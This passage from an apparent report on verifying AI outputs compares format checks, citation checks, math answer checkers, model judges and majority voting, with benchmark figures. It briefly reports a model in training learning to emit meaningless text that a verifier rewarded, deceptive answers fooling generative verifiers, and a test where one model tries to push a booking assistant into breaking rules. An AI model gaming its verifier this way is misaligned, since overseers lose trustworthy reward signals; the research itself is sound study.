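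The same thing happens with short answers. The examples below come from Singh and colleagues, with F1 calculated from the formula above.

| Reference | Output | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | Yes | 0.00 |
| December 1st | First of December | Yes | 0.40 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | No | 0.57 |
| country music artist | American country music artist | No | 0.86 |

The last output is wrong because the source text does not call the artist American. Both wrong outputs score higher than both right ones, so no threshold could accept the right pair and reject the wrong pair. These cases are hand-picked, and overlap does better when wrong answers have nothing in common with the reference. But a model that copies most of an answer from its source and changes one detail makes the kind of error that overlap misses.

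### Citations that exist and citations that support

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A real study can support a claim and still be out of date or cover the wrong group of patients.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the same citations for both existence and support. They had 14 models search the web and write reports on questions from a set of 130. A parser paired each sentence with its citations, and software opened the links. A link passed the existence test if it returned readable content. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A page failed the support test if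 it contradicted the sentence or did not mention those facts.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 proprietary models, 94% to 100% of links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Support also fell as the models searched more, and a check of the links alone would have missed the decline. When GPT-5.4 was limited to 2 tool calls, 78.6% of its citations supported their claims. With a limit of 150, only 16.7% did, while the share of working links barely changed, from 100.0% to 99.2%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of supporting citations fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, and all its links worked at both limits.

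The size of the gap is uncertain. The support figures come from a model judge, which Onweller and colleagues adjusted after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they give no error rate. Their parser also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so earlier sentences may count as unsupported if the writer meant the citation to cover only the last one. Other methods give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a framework called FACT, which put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These figures are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ, but they suggest that the results depend heavily on the method of measurement.

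Failing an existence check does not prove that a model invented the source either. Onweller and colleagues' failed links include paywalled pages and sites that block automated visitors. Lookups in scholarly databases can also miss real sources, because the databases are incomplete and people make mistakes in references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures the rate of unmatched citations before language models existed and attributes only the later excess to invention. This method can estimate a total across many papers, but it cannot show whether a particular unmatched reference is real.

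The wording of a reference contains some evidence about whether the source exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from 10 models against three databases, then trained a classifier to predict the result from the text of the reference alone. Given one invented and one real reference, the classifier rated the invented one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time, or 83.4% for models it had not been trained on. Because the labels came from the databases, the classifier may have learned to flag real references that the databases don't list. A real reference may also fail to support the claim it is cited for.

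### Tasks that are about form

A surface check can determine whether an output follows an instruction about form. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark made up of such instructions, for example to write more than 400 words or to use a keyword at least three times.

Counting code may apply an instruction more strictly than the person who gave it intended. Zhou and colleagues also report a looser score, for which they repeat the check after removing formatting marks and any opening or closing line, such as "Sure, here it is". This corrects some false rejections but can create false acceptances, because a response that breaks a rule in its first line may pass once that line is gone.

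IFBench, from Pyatkin and colleagues' *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), adds new instructions of the same kind. Singh and colleagues note that Pyatkin and colleagues showed that models overfit to existing benchmarks, so a high score on familiar instructions does not mean that a model will follow unfamiliar ones. The checks remain accurate, since counting words is no harder for a new instruction. But they don't cover the rest of the response, so a 500-word essay with the keyword in three places passes even if everything in it is false.

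Tool calls are a mixed case, because part of what makes a call right is its structure. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, wrote a program that compares an agent's calls with a reference list and gives four scores:

| Score | What the program compares | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | The set of tools called | 92.5% |
| Parameters | The names of each call's arguments | 82.5% |
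| Sequence | The tool at each position in the list | 97.5% |
| Coverage | The share of the required tools that appear | 98.3% |

To validate the program, people reviewed its scores on 120 difficult tasks and agreed with 445 of the 480 verdicts, or 92.7%. Parameters accounted for 21 of the 35 disagreements. The program gives a call full marks if its argument names match those in the reference, half marks if it has extra arguments, and none if any are missing. In about 16 of the 21 cases, the agent had added an argument that the tool allowed but the reference did not contain, so the program gave half marks to a call that the reviewer considered correct.

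The overall figure probably overstates how well the program agrees with human reviewers. The reviewers saw its scores before giving their verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Only one person reviewed each task, so there is no measure of how often reviewers would disagree with each other. On the other hand, Verma and colleagues deliberately included many calls with imperfect scores, which are the most open to dispute.

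Agreement of 92.7% can still be too low for some purposes, such as ranking model judges. Verma and colleagues ranked six judges by how closely their verdicts matched the program's. They also ranked the judges on the 120 reviewed tasks after correcting the program's scores wherever the reviewer disagreed. QwQ-32B dropped from first to third, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last to second.

The validation also provides little evidence about argument values, because the parameter score covers only argument names. The 180-minute meeting with Leo would get full marks on all four scores because the agent called the right tool once and included every required argument. A structural check can determine which tools an agent called and in what order, but not whether the agent used them to do the right thing.

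### How much a verdict tells

None of these papers report the Youden index (J) for their surface checks, but the figures above allow rough estimates. For the small models, the estimates use the prompt that only asked for JSON and count an output as right if it has the right answer in any format. For the text records in the Structured Output Benchmark, an output is right if the object matches the reference exactly. A citation is right if the model judge found that it supports its claim, and the estimates assume that every such citation also passed the other two tests.

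| Check | Outputs | Right outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Small models, two-step sums | 10% | 44% | −0.34 |
| Valid JSON | Small models, true-or-false logic | 74% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Valid JSON | Small models, all tasks | 61% | 62% | −0.01 |
| Valid JSON | GPT-OSS-20B, text records | 100% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Valid JSON | GPT-5.4, text records | 100% | 99.8% | 0.00 |
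| Link works | Claude Opus 4.5, citations | 100% | 94% | 0.06 |
| Page on topic | Claude Opus 4.5, citations | 100% | 81% | 0.19 |

The same schema check has a J of 0.23 on GPT-OSS-20B and almost zero on GPT-5.4. The check is more informative on GPT-OSS-20B because that model still makes formatting mistakes, and any object with one is wrong. GPT-5.4 makes almost none, so nearly all its errors are in the values, where a schema check cannot find them. Format checks therefore become less informative as models get better at formatting, even if they still make many other mistakes.

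The results for small models show that valid JSON can be more common among wrong answers than right ones. On two-step sums, 10% of the right answers were in valid JSON, compared with 44% of the wrong ones, possibly because a model that wrote out its working was more likely to reach the right answer and less likely to produce clean JSON. On true-or-false logic, validity was a good guide to correctness. These figures combine three models, so they may partly reflect differences between the models rather than between individual responses.

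The rejected sums were false rejections if the specification only required answers a person could read, but not if it required JSON for a program. A failed surface check therefore shows that an output is wrong only if the task requires the form being checked and the check's code is no stricter than the task. The code was stricter than the task in the cases of the comma before a closing bracket, the page behind a paywall and the optional argument.

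A passed check shows only that certain errors are absent, so its value depends on how common those errors were. The citation tests support the premise that a property closer to correctness is a better guide. Checking that the link opens accepts 94% of unsupported citations, while checking that the page is on topic accepts 81%. But a check that requires more understanding doesn't necessarily track correctness better. A model has to read and understand the page to judge its topic, yet this check still misses most of the errors, because a page can be on topic without supporting the claim. On true-or-false logic, a plain parser separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the topic check did for citations.

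Running a cheap surface check first can still save money, because an output that fails a genuine requirement needs no further checking. On the text records, a schema check would remove about 14% of GPT-OSS-20B's objects and about 0.1% of GPT-5.4's.

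## Semantic checks: matching a reference answer and judging meaning

A semantic check tests what an output means, either by comparing it with a reference answer or by asking a language model to judge it. It can catch errors that surface checks miss, such as the calendar entry with the wrong duration. But every semantic check has to interpret text, and it can misinterpret it. Programs that match answers against a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Model judges handle more forms but more often accept wrong answers. Both tendencies have exceptions, and which method tracks correctness better depends largely on how many ways a correct answer can be written.

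### How an answer checker works

Suppose the reference answer to a probability question is 1/2, and a model ends a page of working with "so the probability is 0.5." An answer checker has to find the 0.5 on that page before it can compare it with 1/2. Models are often prompted to put their final answer in a box in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, and the checker extracts the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it may take the last number. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

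The checker then normalises both answers, for example by removing spaces and full stops and replacing different LaTeX commands for a fraction with a single one. Finally, it compares them. A thorough checker has three ways to do this and tries each only if the previous one finds no match.

| Comparison | Finds a match if | 1/2 and 0.5 | x(x + 1) and x² + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | The characters are the same | No match | No match |
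| Number | The values differ by less than a tolerance | Match | Neither is a number |
| Symbolic | Algebra software reduces the difference to zero | Not needed | Match |

The checker accepts an answer if any comparison succeeds, so adding a comparison can only turn rejections into acceptances. This reduces false rejections but risks more false acceptances.

By the two tests of depth, comparing strings is shallow, and comparing expressions is deep as long as the software can parse them. But algebra software doesn't take the question into account. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigonometry problem with the reference answer π/4. A rule-based checker rejected a model's answer of 45°, which is the same angle.

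### Equivalent answers that checkers reject

The most detailed evidence on false rejections comes from Xin, who applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 reference answers and ran four checkers on the edited answers. Many of the edits keep the meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing 1/3 as 12/36. Others change it, such as adding one to a number. A few, such as adding a unit or the words "The answer is", produce answers that only some specifications allow. Xin reports these separately and does not count rejecting them as an error.

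Two of the checkers are settings of math-verify, the open-source program mentioned earlier, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. The third, from the DeepSeekMath project, tidies up two strings and compares them. The fourth is a cascade of all three comparisons from the table above. The next table gives the share of equivalent rewrites that each checker accepted.

| Checker | Accepted, forms it is meant to handle | Returned a verdict | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
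|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100.0% | 41.7% |

Xin's headline result is the range in the first column, from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the figures in that column cover different sets of rewrites. For instance, the string normaliser is not meant for sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all of them. The last column, calculated from Xin's rejection rates, includes the forms left out of the first. There, the string normaliser and the cascade are almost level. Where the cascade returned a verdict, the two disagreed on only 0.4% of rewrites.

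This is a poor result for the deeper check. The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite it could parse, but it crashed on 12.7% of all equivalent rewrites while converting the text into mathematics, before it could compare answers. These included all 2,062 unreduced fractions, which algebra software ought to recognize as equivalent.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of failures in math-verify's LaTeX setting, 74.1% in its plain setting and 50.3% in the string normaliser. Both math-verify settings accept a LaTeX fraction for one half but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the main problem is tidying up strings, whereas people had assumed it was parsing difficult mathematics.

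The percentages partly reflect the make-up of the test, since about half the rewrites change only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of rewritten sets, but sets account for 3.8% of its failures because the test included only 634 rewritten sets. Still, set and interval notation appears in only 0.1% of the answers in the public collections that Xin used, so stray punctuation is probably the more common problem in ordinary mathematics problems, and it is much easier to fix.

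Xin generated 2,000 of the reference answers to get enough of the rare forms. Without those 2,000, acceptance varies less, from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade is slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

The edits that change meaning exposed a false acceptance as well. The cascade's numeric comparison has a relative tolerance, so it treats an answer a as equal to a reference b if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × |b|

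If the reference answer b is 9,999, the permitted difference is slightly less than 1, and the cascade rejects 10,000. If b is 10,000, the permitted difference is exactly 1, and the cascade accepts 10,001. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade accepted all 206 whose references were 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, while the other three checkers rejected every one. An average false-acceptance rate of 16.0% would not show this pattern. AutoPyVerifier's fixed tolerance of 0.000001 is instead too loose for very small numbers. Neither tolerance suits every question, since an error of 0.01% is harmless in a measured distance but makes a count wrong.

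The edits that depend on the specification show how much a benchmark score can depend on the checker. The three checkers that returned verdicts on boxed answers accepted between 0.0% and 75.1% of them, and each accepted fewer than half of the answers that began with "The answer is". The two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of all equivalent rewrites, so readers can't tell how answers were marked if a paper names the library but not the setting.

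### Rejections of real answers

Xin's test doesn't contain full stops, sets and unreduced fractions in the proportions that models write them. To measure errors on real responses, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each. They compared the checkers with GPT-4o's judgments of whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people labelled 1,000 examples, and GPT-4o agreed with them closely (kappa 0.93).

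The table shows the recall of three rule-based checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the models that wrote responses. The last column is for a separate set of questions in subjects such as physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (compares strings) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
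| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| math-verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was at least 98% throughout, so nearly everything the checkers accepted was right. Huang and colleagues put average recall in mathematics at 86%, but only the string comparison averages that low. The other two checkers, which interpret LaTeX, average 92% and 93%. Going beyond string comparison therefore raised recall by 6 or 7 points on average, and by more on the general science questions.

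Recall also falls as models get better. On the two reasoning models in the study, math-verify's recall averaged 92%, lower than on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the harder problems, whose answers often take complicated forms. If this trend continues, a checker that was good enough for one generation of models will reject a larger share of the next generation's correct answers.

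Gupta and Joshi report that an audit called TinyV examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. Most of the mistakes came from differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of right answers that the checker rejected, so it is compatible with a checker whose recall is quite high, as long as the model is usually right. For example, a checker might reject every wrong answer and 10% of right ones. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, the checker rejects 400 wrong answers and 60 right ones, so 13% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets 900 right, the checker rejects 100 wrong answers and 90 right ones, and the figure rises to 47%.

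Better matching cannot fix errors in the reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tried to collect wrong answers by gathering responses that did not match the reference. Of these responses, 16.4% were right but had not matched, either because the reference was incomplete or because the comparison had failed.

### Adding a language model to the checker

Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, so one way to improve them is to keep their acceptances and have a language model review their rejections. Huang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Used alone, the model accepted an average of 76% of right answers, against 93% for the rule-based checker math-verify. They suggest that small models overthink simple cases. Together, the model and math-verify accepted 96%. Precision fell slightly, from 98.8% to 95.4% on Skywork-OR1,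 the hardest of the four mathematics sets.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, using different verifiers to supply the reward. In every hybrid, the language-model verifier reviewed only the answers that math-verify had rejected. Each column shows results for one set of training problems. Scores for DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and scores for general science come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

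| Verifier during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| math-verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with the small reasoning model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Hybrid with general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Hybrid with the small model after fine-tuning | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Fewer false rejections led to better models in four of these runs. The gain was largest in general science, where math-verify's recall was lowest. TinyV provides similar evidence. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing its false rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

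The last row is the exception. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small reasoning model on examples of verification, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on the answers that math-verify rejected. Despite these gains, the models trained with it were worse. On DeepScaleR, the verifier's rewards rose sharply after about 450 training steps, while the scores GPT-4o gave the same responses fell. The model in training had learned to produce meaningless text that the verifier accepted, much as some other model judges accept empty or generic responses.

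xVerify-3B-Ia held up better. It is a discriminative verifier, which means that it gives its verdict directly, whereas a generative verifier writes out its reasoning first. During training on DeepScaleR, the average reward from the hybrid with xVerify never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. In a separate test with deliberately deceptive answers, it accepted about 1% or less of each main type, while the fine-tuned model accepted 11% to 35%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a written chain of reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. They recommend discriminative verifiers for training, though they trained only one model with one.

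Before fine-tuning, the small reasoning model also did badly on the deceptive answers, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the model in training was too weak to find the verifier's errors. A training run without visible cheating is therefore limited evidence that a verifier is safe to use with a stronger model.

### Answers with many correct forms

Most answers in DeepScaleR are short, and many are numbers. Answers that are matrices, sets or long formulas are much harder to match. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference is an infinite product indexed by n, and the model wrote the same product indexed by m. The name of the index doesn't affect the value, but the rule-based check did not match the two.

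To compare verifiers on such answers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 cases on which math-verify and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed. Only math-verify accepted the answer in 100 of them, and only o3 accepted it in the other 100. Two people labelled each case and could answer "I don't know". Principia VerifyBench consists of the 168 cases on which both gave the same clear label. The answer was equivalent to the reference in 75 of these and not equivalent in 93. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Aggarwal and colleagues report.

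| Verifier | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 93) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 5 | 88 | 6.0% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 49 | 5 | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 8 | 92.3% |
| o3 | 70 | 5 | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69 | 2 | 95.2% |

The 6.0% for math-verify does not measure its usual accuracy, because the test included only cases where math-verify and o3 disagreed. One of them had to be wrong in each case, and it was nearly always math-verify. The test also leaves out cases in which both made the same mistake, and dropping the 32 cases without a clear label probably removed some of the hardest.

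Of the 93 answers that math-verify accepted in this sample, 88 were wrong. Rule-based checkers are not known for accepting wrong answers. This result contradicts the idea that an answer is almost certainly right once it passes the rules, at least for complicated answers. The sample cannot show how common such errors are, because Aggarwal and colleagues fixed the number of cases of each type.

Their training runs show when a better verifier is worth using. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 13.3 on mathematics and science benchmarks before training.

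| Verifier during training | Score after DeepScaleR | Score after Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, the choice of verifier changed the result by less than 2 points. On the Principia Collection, whose answers are all objects such as matrices and piecewise functions, it changed the result by more than 22. Training with general-verifier left the model worse than it had been before, even though this verifier had agreed with people on 82.7% of the 168 hard cases, against math-verify's 6.0%. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the same verifier had helped. Aggarwal and colleagues infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious harm in training. Whatever the explanation, agreement with people on a fixed set of answers did not predict which of these two verifiers would train the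 better model.

### Specialised and general judges

A developer can train a model specifically to compare answers or instruct a general model to do it. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Yin and colleagues' VerifierBench, compared the two approaches on 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered each question once, and annotators with backgrounds in these subjects judged 45% of its answers consistent with the reference.

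Specialised verifiers were usually stricter than general models. When the verifiers saw complete responses and had to give a short verdict, xVerify-8B-I accepted 85% of right answers and the general model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 94%. The overall accuracies imply that xVerify-8B-I accepted about 6% of wrong answers and Qwen2.5-7B about 25%. But a good general model can do better than both. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-14B accepted 94% of right answers and about 11% of wrong ones.

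These rates depend on details unrelated to the answers. When Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's output limit from 8 tokens to about 4,000, its recall dropped from 94% to 76%, although the questions and responses stayed the same. The reasoning models, by contrast, never reached a valid verdict with only 8 tokens.

These recall figures also depend on the test, so none of them should be treated as a fixed property of the verifier. xVerify-3B-Ia accepted between 93% and 99% of right answers on Huang and colleagues' four mathematics sets, but only 57% on Li and colleagues' mathematics questions. Li and colleagues chose university and competition problems and had the verifier read the whole response, which averaged more than 4,500 tokens. Either choice might explain part of the gap. Their labels also came from people rather than GPT-4o.

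### Judging without a reference answer

Many tasks, such as writing a letter or handling a customer's complaint, have no reference answer. A model judge can instead read the task and the output and decide whether the output is acceptable. To make this decision less vague, a developer can write a rubric, a list of separate criteria. A rubric for medical advice might ask whether the response names the likely cause, warns about a dangerous interaction and says when to see a doctor. The judge marks each criterion, and a program adds up the marks and accepts the output if the total is above a threshold. People can then see why a response failed. But the criteria can also be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi point out that a judge may apply a bad rubric perfectly.

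A judge is instructed to assess meaning, but it is a model that relies on learned associations between pieces of text. If confident, well-organised prose was usually correct in its training data, the judge may approve such prose even when it is false. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that measured this effect in a process reward model, which scores the steps of an argument. Researchers trained a model to get higher scores from it, and about 43% of the gain disappeared when they rephrased the trained model's responses. Rephrasing keeps the meaning, so this judge fails the wording test that defines a deep check.

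Wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without a reference answer accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes look more plausible. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

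### A judge that invented violations

Judges can also be far too strict. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, built a test in which one model plays a customer and tries to get a flight-booking assistant to break its rules. Code could check 16 of the assistant's 20 rules. For the other four, a judge looked for violations during training:

| Rule | Violations flagged by the judge that people confirmed |
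|---|---|
| Mention premium options when they are available | 65% |
| Keep internal pricing information private | 18% |
| Suggest a return flight when appropriate | 12% |
| Get explicit confirmation before changing a booking | 0% |

Two people labelled 208 instances and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.985. The judge matched their verdicts on only 39.6% of instances, less often than a coin toss would. Most of its errors in the table are false rejections, where it flagged acceptable behaviour as a violation.

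The judge may have misjudged when a rule applied. The confirmation rule applies only when the assistant is about to make, change or cancel a booking, and the assistant rarely got that far. In one evaluation, it made 461 searches but only 9 attempts to hold or book a flight. A judge that looked for a confirmation in every conversation would find it missing in nearly all of them. Mishra and colleagues do not test this explanation.

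Before the human check, they had tested the judge only for self-consistency, or whether it gave the same verdict when asked again, and a consistent judge can still be wrong every time. The errors also affected training. Under one method, flagged violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a hard-coded check confirmed none of them.

The judge's errors had little effect on the study's main result. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with code, the share of the 20 rules that their best customer models had got the assistant to break fell only from 60% to 55%. Each rule counts once, however many times the judge flags it, so hundreds of wrong verdicts about a single rule can change the total by at most one. The two annotators helped write the paper, and the replacement code may miss violations that depend on meaning, but neither is likely to explain such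 a low rate of agreement.

Other judges agree with people far more often. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 95.2% of deliberately hard cases, and Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, agreed on 92.3%. Those judges only had to decide whether two expressions stand for the same object. Mishra and colleagues' judge had to work out whether a rule applied, find the relevant events in a long conversation, and decide whether the assistant had complied. The models also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that no single accuracy figure applies to all model judges and that a reference makes a judge's task much easier.

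### Several judges with the same blind spots

One response to unreliable judges is to ask several and take a majority vote. If nine judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, a majority will accept a given wrong answer only about 2% of the time.

In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), whose study Gupta and Joshi cite, found that nine leading models used as judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula relates the effective number of votes to r, the average correlation between n judges:

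effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine judges and two effective votes, the correlation r is about 0.44. This is consistent with Iyengar's result on MATH-500, where at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Adding more judges would barely help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would provide only about 2.3 effective votes.

Disagreement between judges can still help identify wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, most of the answers on which verifiers disagreed were wrong. A system could therefore reject disputed answers or send them to a person, but it would still miss wrong answers that all the judges accept.

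### Which way each method errs

The next table compares the two error rates for verifiers where both are available. The first three rows come from Gupta and Joshi. The false-acceptance rates in the last three rows are the estimates from Li and colleagues' accuracies.

| Verifier | Test | False acceptances | False rejections | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
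| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | Answers corrupted on purpose | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| xVerify-8B-I, a specialised verifier | Four sciences | about 6% | 15% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | Four sciences | about 25% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model | Four sciences | about 11% | 6% | 0.83 |

The rows for MATH-500 and Qwen2.5-7B show the usual pattern, but there are exceptions. The language models AceMath-7B-RM and xVerify-8B-I reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones, and Mishra and colleagues' judge probably did too. Among rule-based checkers, Xin's cascade accepts large numbers that are off by one, and math-verify accepted 88 wrong answers among Aggarwal and colleagues' hard cases.

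The MATH-500 rows also show that a deeper check is not always a better guide to correctness. The rule-based checker has a J of 0.90 and the language model has 0.50, even though only the model can recognise a paraphrase. Answers on MATH-500 are mostly short, so recognising paraphrases helps little there, and the model's false acceptances lower its J considerably. A language-model judge can help much more on general science questions, where rule-based checkers reject around half of the right answers or more.

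These rates also determine whether to combine the two methods. If the language model in the table reviewed everything that the rule-based checker rejected on MATH-500, it would review every wrong answer and accept 33.6% of them. Even if it also accepted every right answer the rules had rejected, the combination's J could not exceed 0.66, well below the 0.90 of the rules alone. Li and colleagues instead propose screening answers with a lenient general model, then having a strict specialised verifier review those that pass. Requiring both to accept reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections, so it suits users for whom accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

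## Logical checks: consistency, deduction and formal proof

Logical checks test how statements relate to one another. A consistency check tests whether a set of statements can all be true at once. A deductive check tests whether a conclusion must be true if its premises are. Formal proof is the strictest form of deduction, in which a program checks every step from a fixed set of axioms to the final statement.

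Suppose a model writes that a train leaves at 9:00, takes two hours and arrives at 12:00. These statements contradict each other, so a consistency check rejects them. If the model changes the arrival time to 11:00, the statements are consistent, and a deductive check accepts the arrival time because it follows from the other two. But the real train might leave at 10:00, and a check that only compares these statements can't find that error. A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but even it can accept a wrong output if the formal version of the task differs from what the user meant.

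### Agreement within an answer and between samples

A completely correct answer must be internally consistent, because true statements never contradict each other. But a consistent answer can still be wrong, as in the example of the 9:00 train.

Software can also check a model's answers by majority voting, which means sampling many answers to the same question and accepting those that match the most common one. If a question has one right answer and two samples disagree, at least one is wrong. But the right answer can be in the minority, so matching the majority is neither necessary nor sufficient for being right.

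If the majority answer to a question is right, this check accepts every right sample and rejects every wrong one, so its Youden index (J) is 1. If the majority answer is wrong, the check rejects every right sample and accepts samples with the most common wrong answer, so J is negative, which is worse than accepting samples at random. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that one older model's majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and 73.33% of the harder questions from AIME 2024.

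Taking more samples does not always help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority. The sampled majority can differ by chance from the answer that the model is most likely to give, or that most likely answer can itself be wrong. Let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer, and let B be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a question with two possible answers,

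probability of a wrong majority = B + (1 − 2B) · V

V shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The error probability equals V when B is 0, so it falls towards 0, but equals 1 − V when B is 1, so it rises towards 1.

| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 65 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 5% |
| 40% | 68% | 95% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside evidence, one generally cannot tell a right majority from a wrong one, because a model can give the same wrong answer almost every time. Agreement mainly measures how stable the vote is. They drew 32 samples for each of 83 problems from AMC, another mathematics competition. Nearly all the samples agreed on some problems, but on others the votes were so scattered that a fresh set of samples could easily have had a different majority.

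Consistency checks have been only modestly accurate in tests. Yin cites SelfCheck, in which a model regenerates parts of a solution and compares them with the original, using no outside information. Its verdicts were right 66.7% of the time, which would be a J of about 0.33 if half the solutions were correct.

Liao and colleagues use an outside check to weight the votes. A language model turns the calculations in each sample into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the result matches the sample's answer, that sample counts for more than one vote. For example, if five samples answer 12 and three answer 15, a plain vote picks 12. But if the programs confirm only the samples that answered 15, and each of those gets two votes, 15 wins six to five.

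They tested this by training models on the answers that won the vote. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% on AIME 2024 before training, 15.8% after training with a plain majority vote, and 20.8% with the weighted vote. On MATH-500, the weighted vote raised the score only from 73.0% to 74.6% compared with the plain vote, which is less than the variation between runs. The weighted vote's advantage was probably larger on AIME because wrong majorities were more common there. Since the plain vote also improved the model's AIME score, even a poor check can provide a useful signal.

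### Translating an instruction into logic

A deductive check needs statements in a formal language. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. To test whether a conclusion follows, software gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. For the train, these are departure = 9, duration = 2, arrival = departure + duration, and arrival ≠ 11. No values satisfy all four, so an arrival time of 11:00 follows from the premises. The solver is reliable, but translating ordinary language into formulas is harder, and a language model usually does that step.

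NSVIF, a system that Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe, tests whether a text follows the instructions in a prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a text about education, in a positive tone, with at most 100 words and either "teacher" or "pupil" in it. A language model first lists the constraints and writes a formula that connects them:

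topic AND tone AND length AND (teacher OR pupil)

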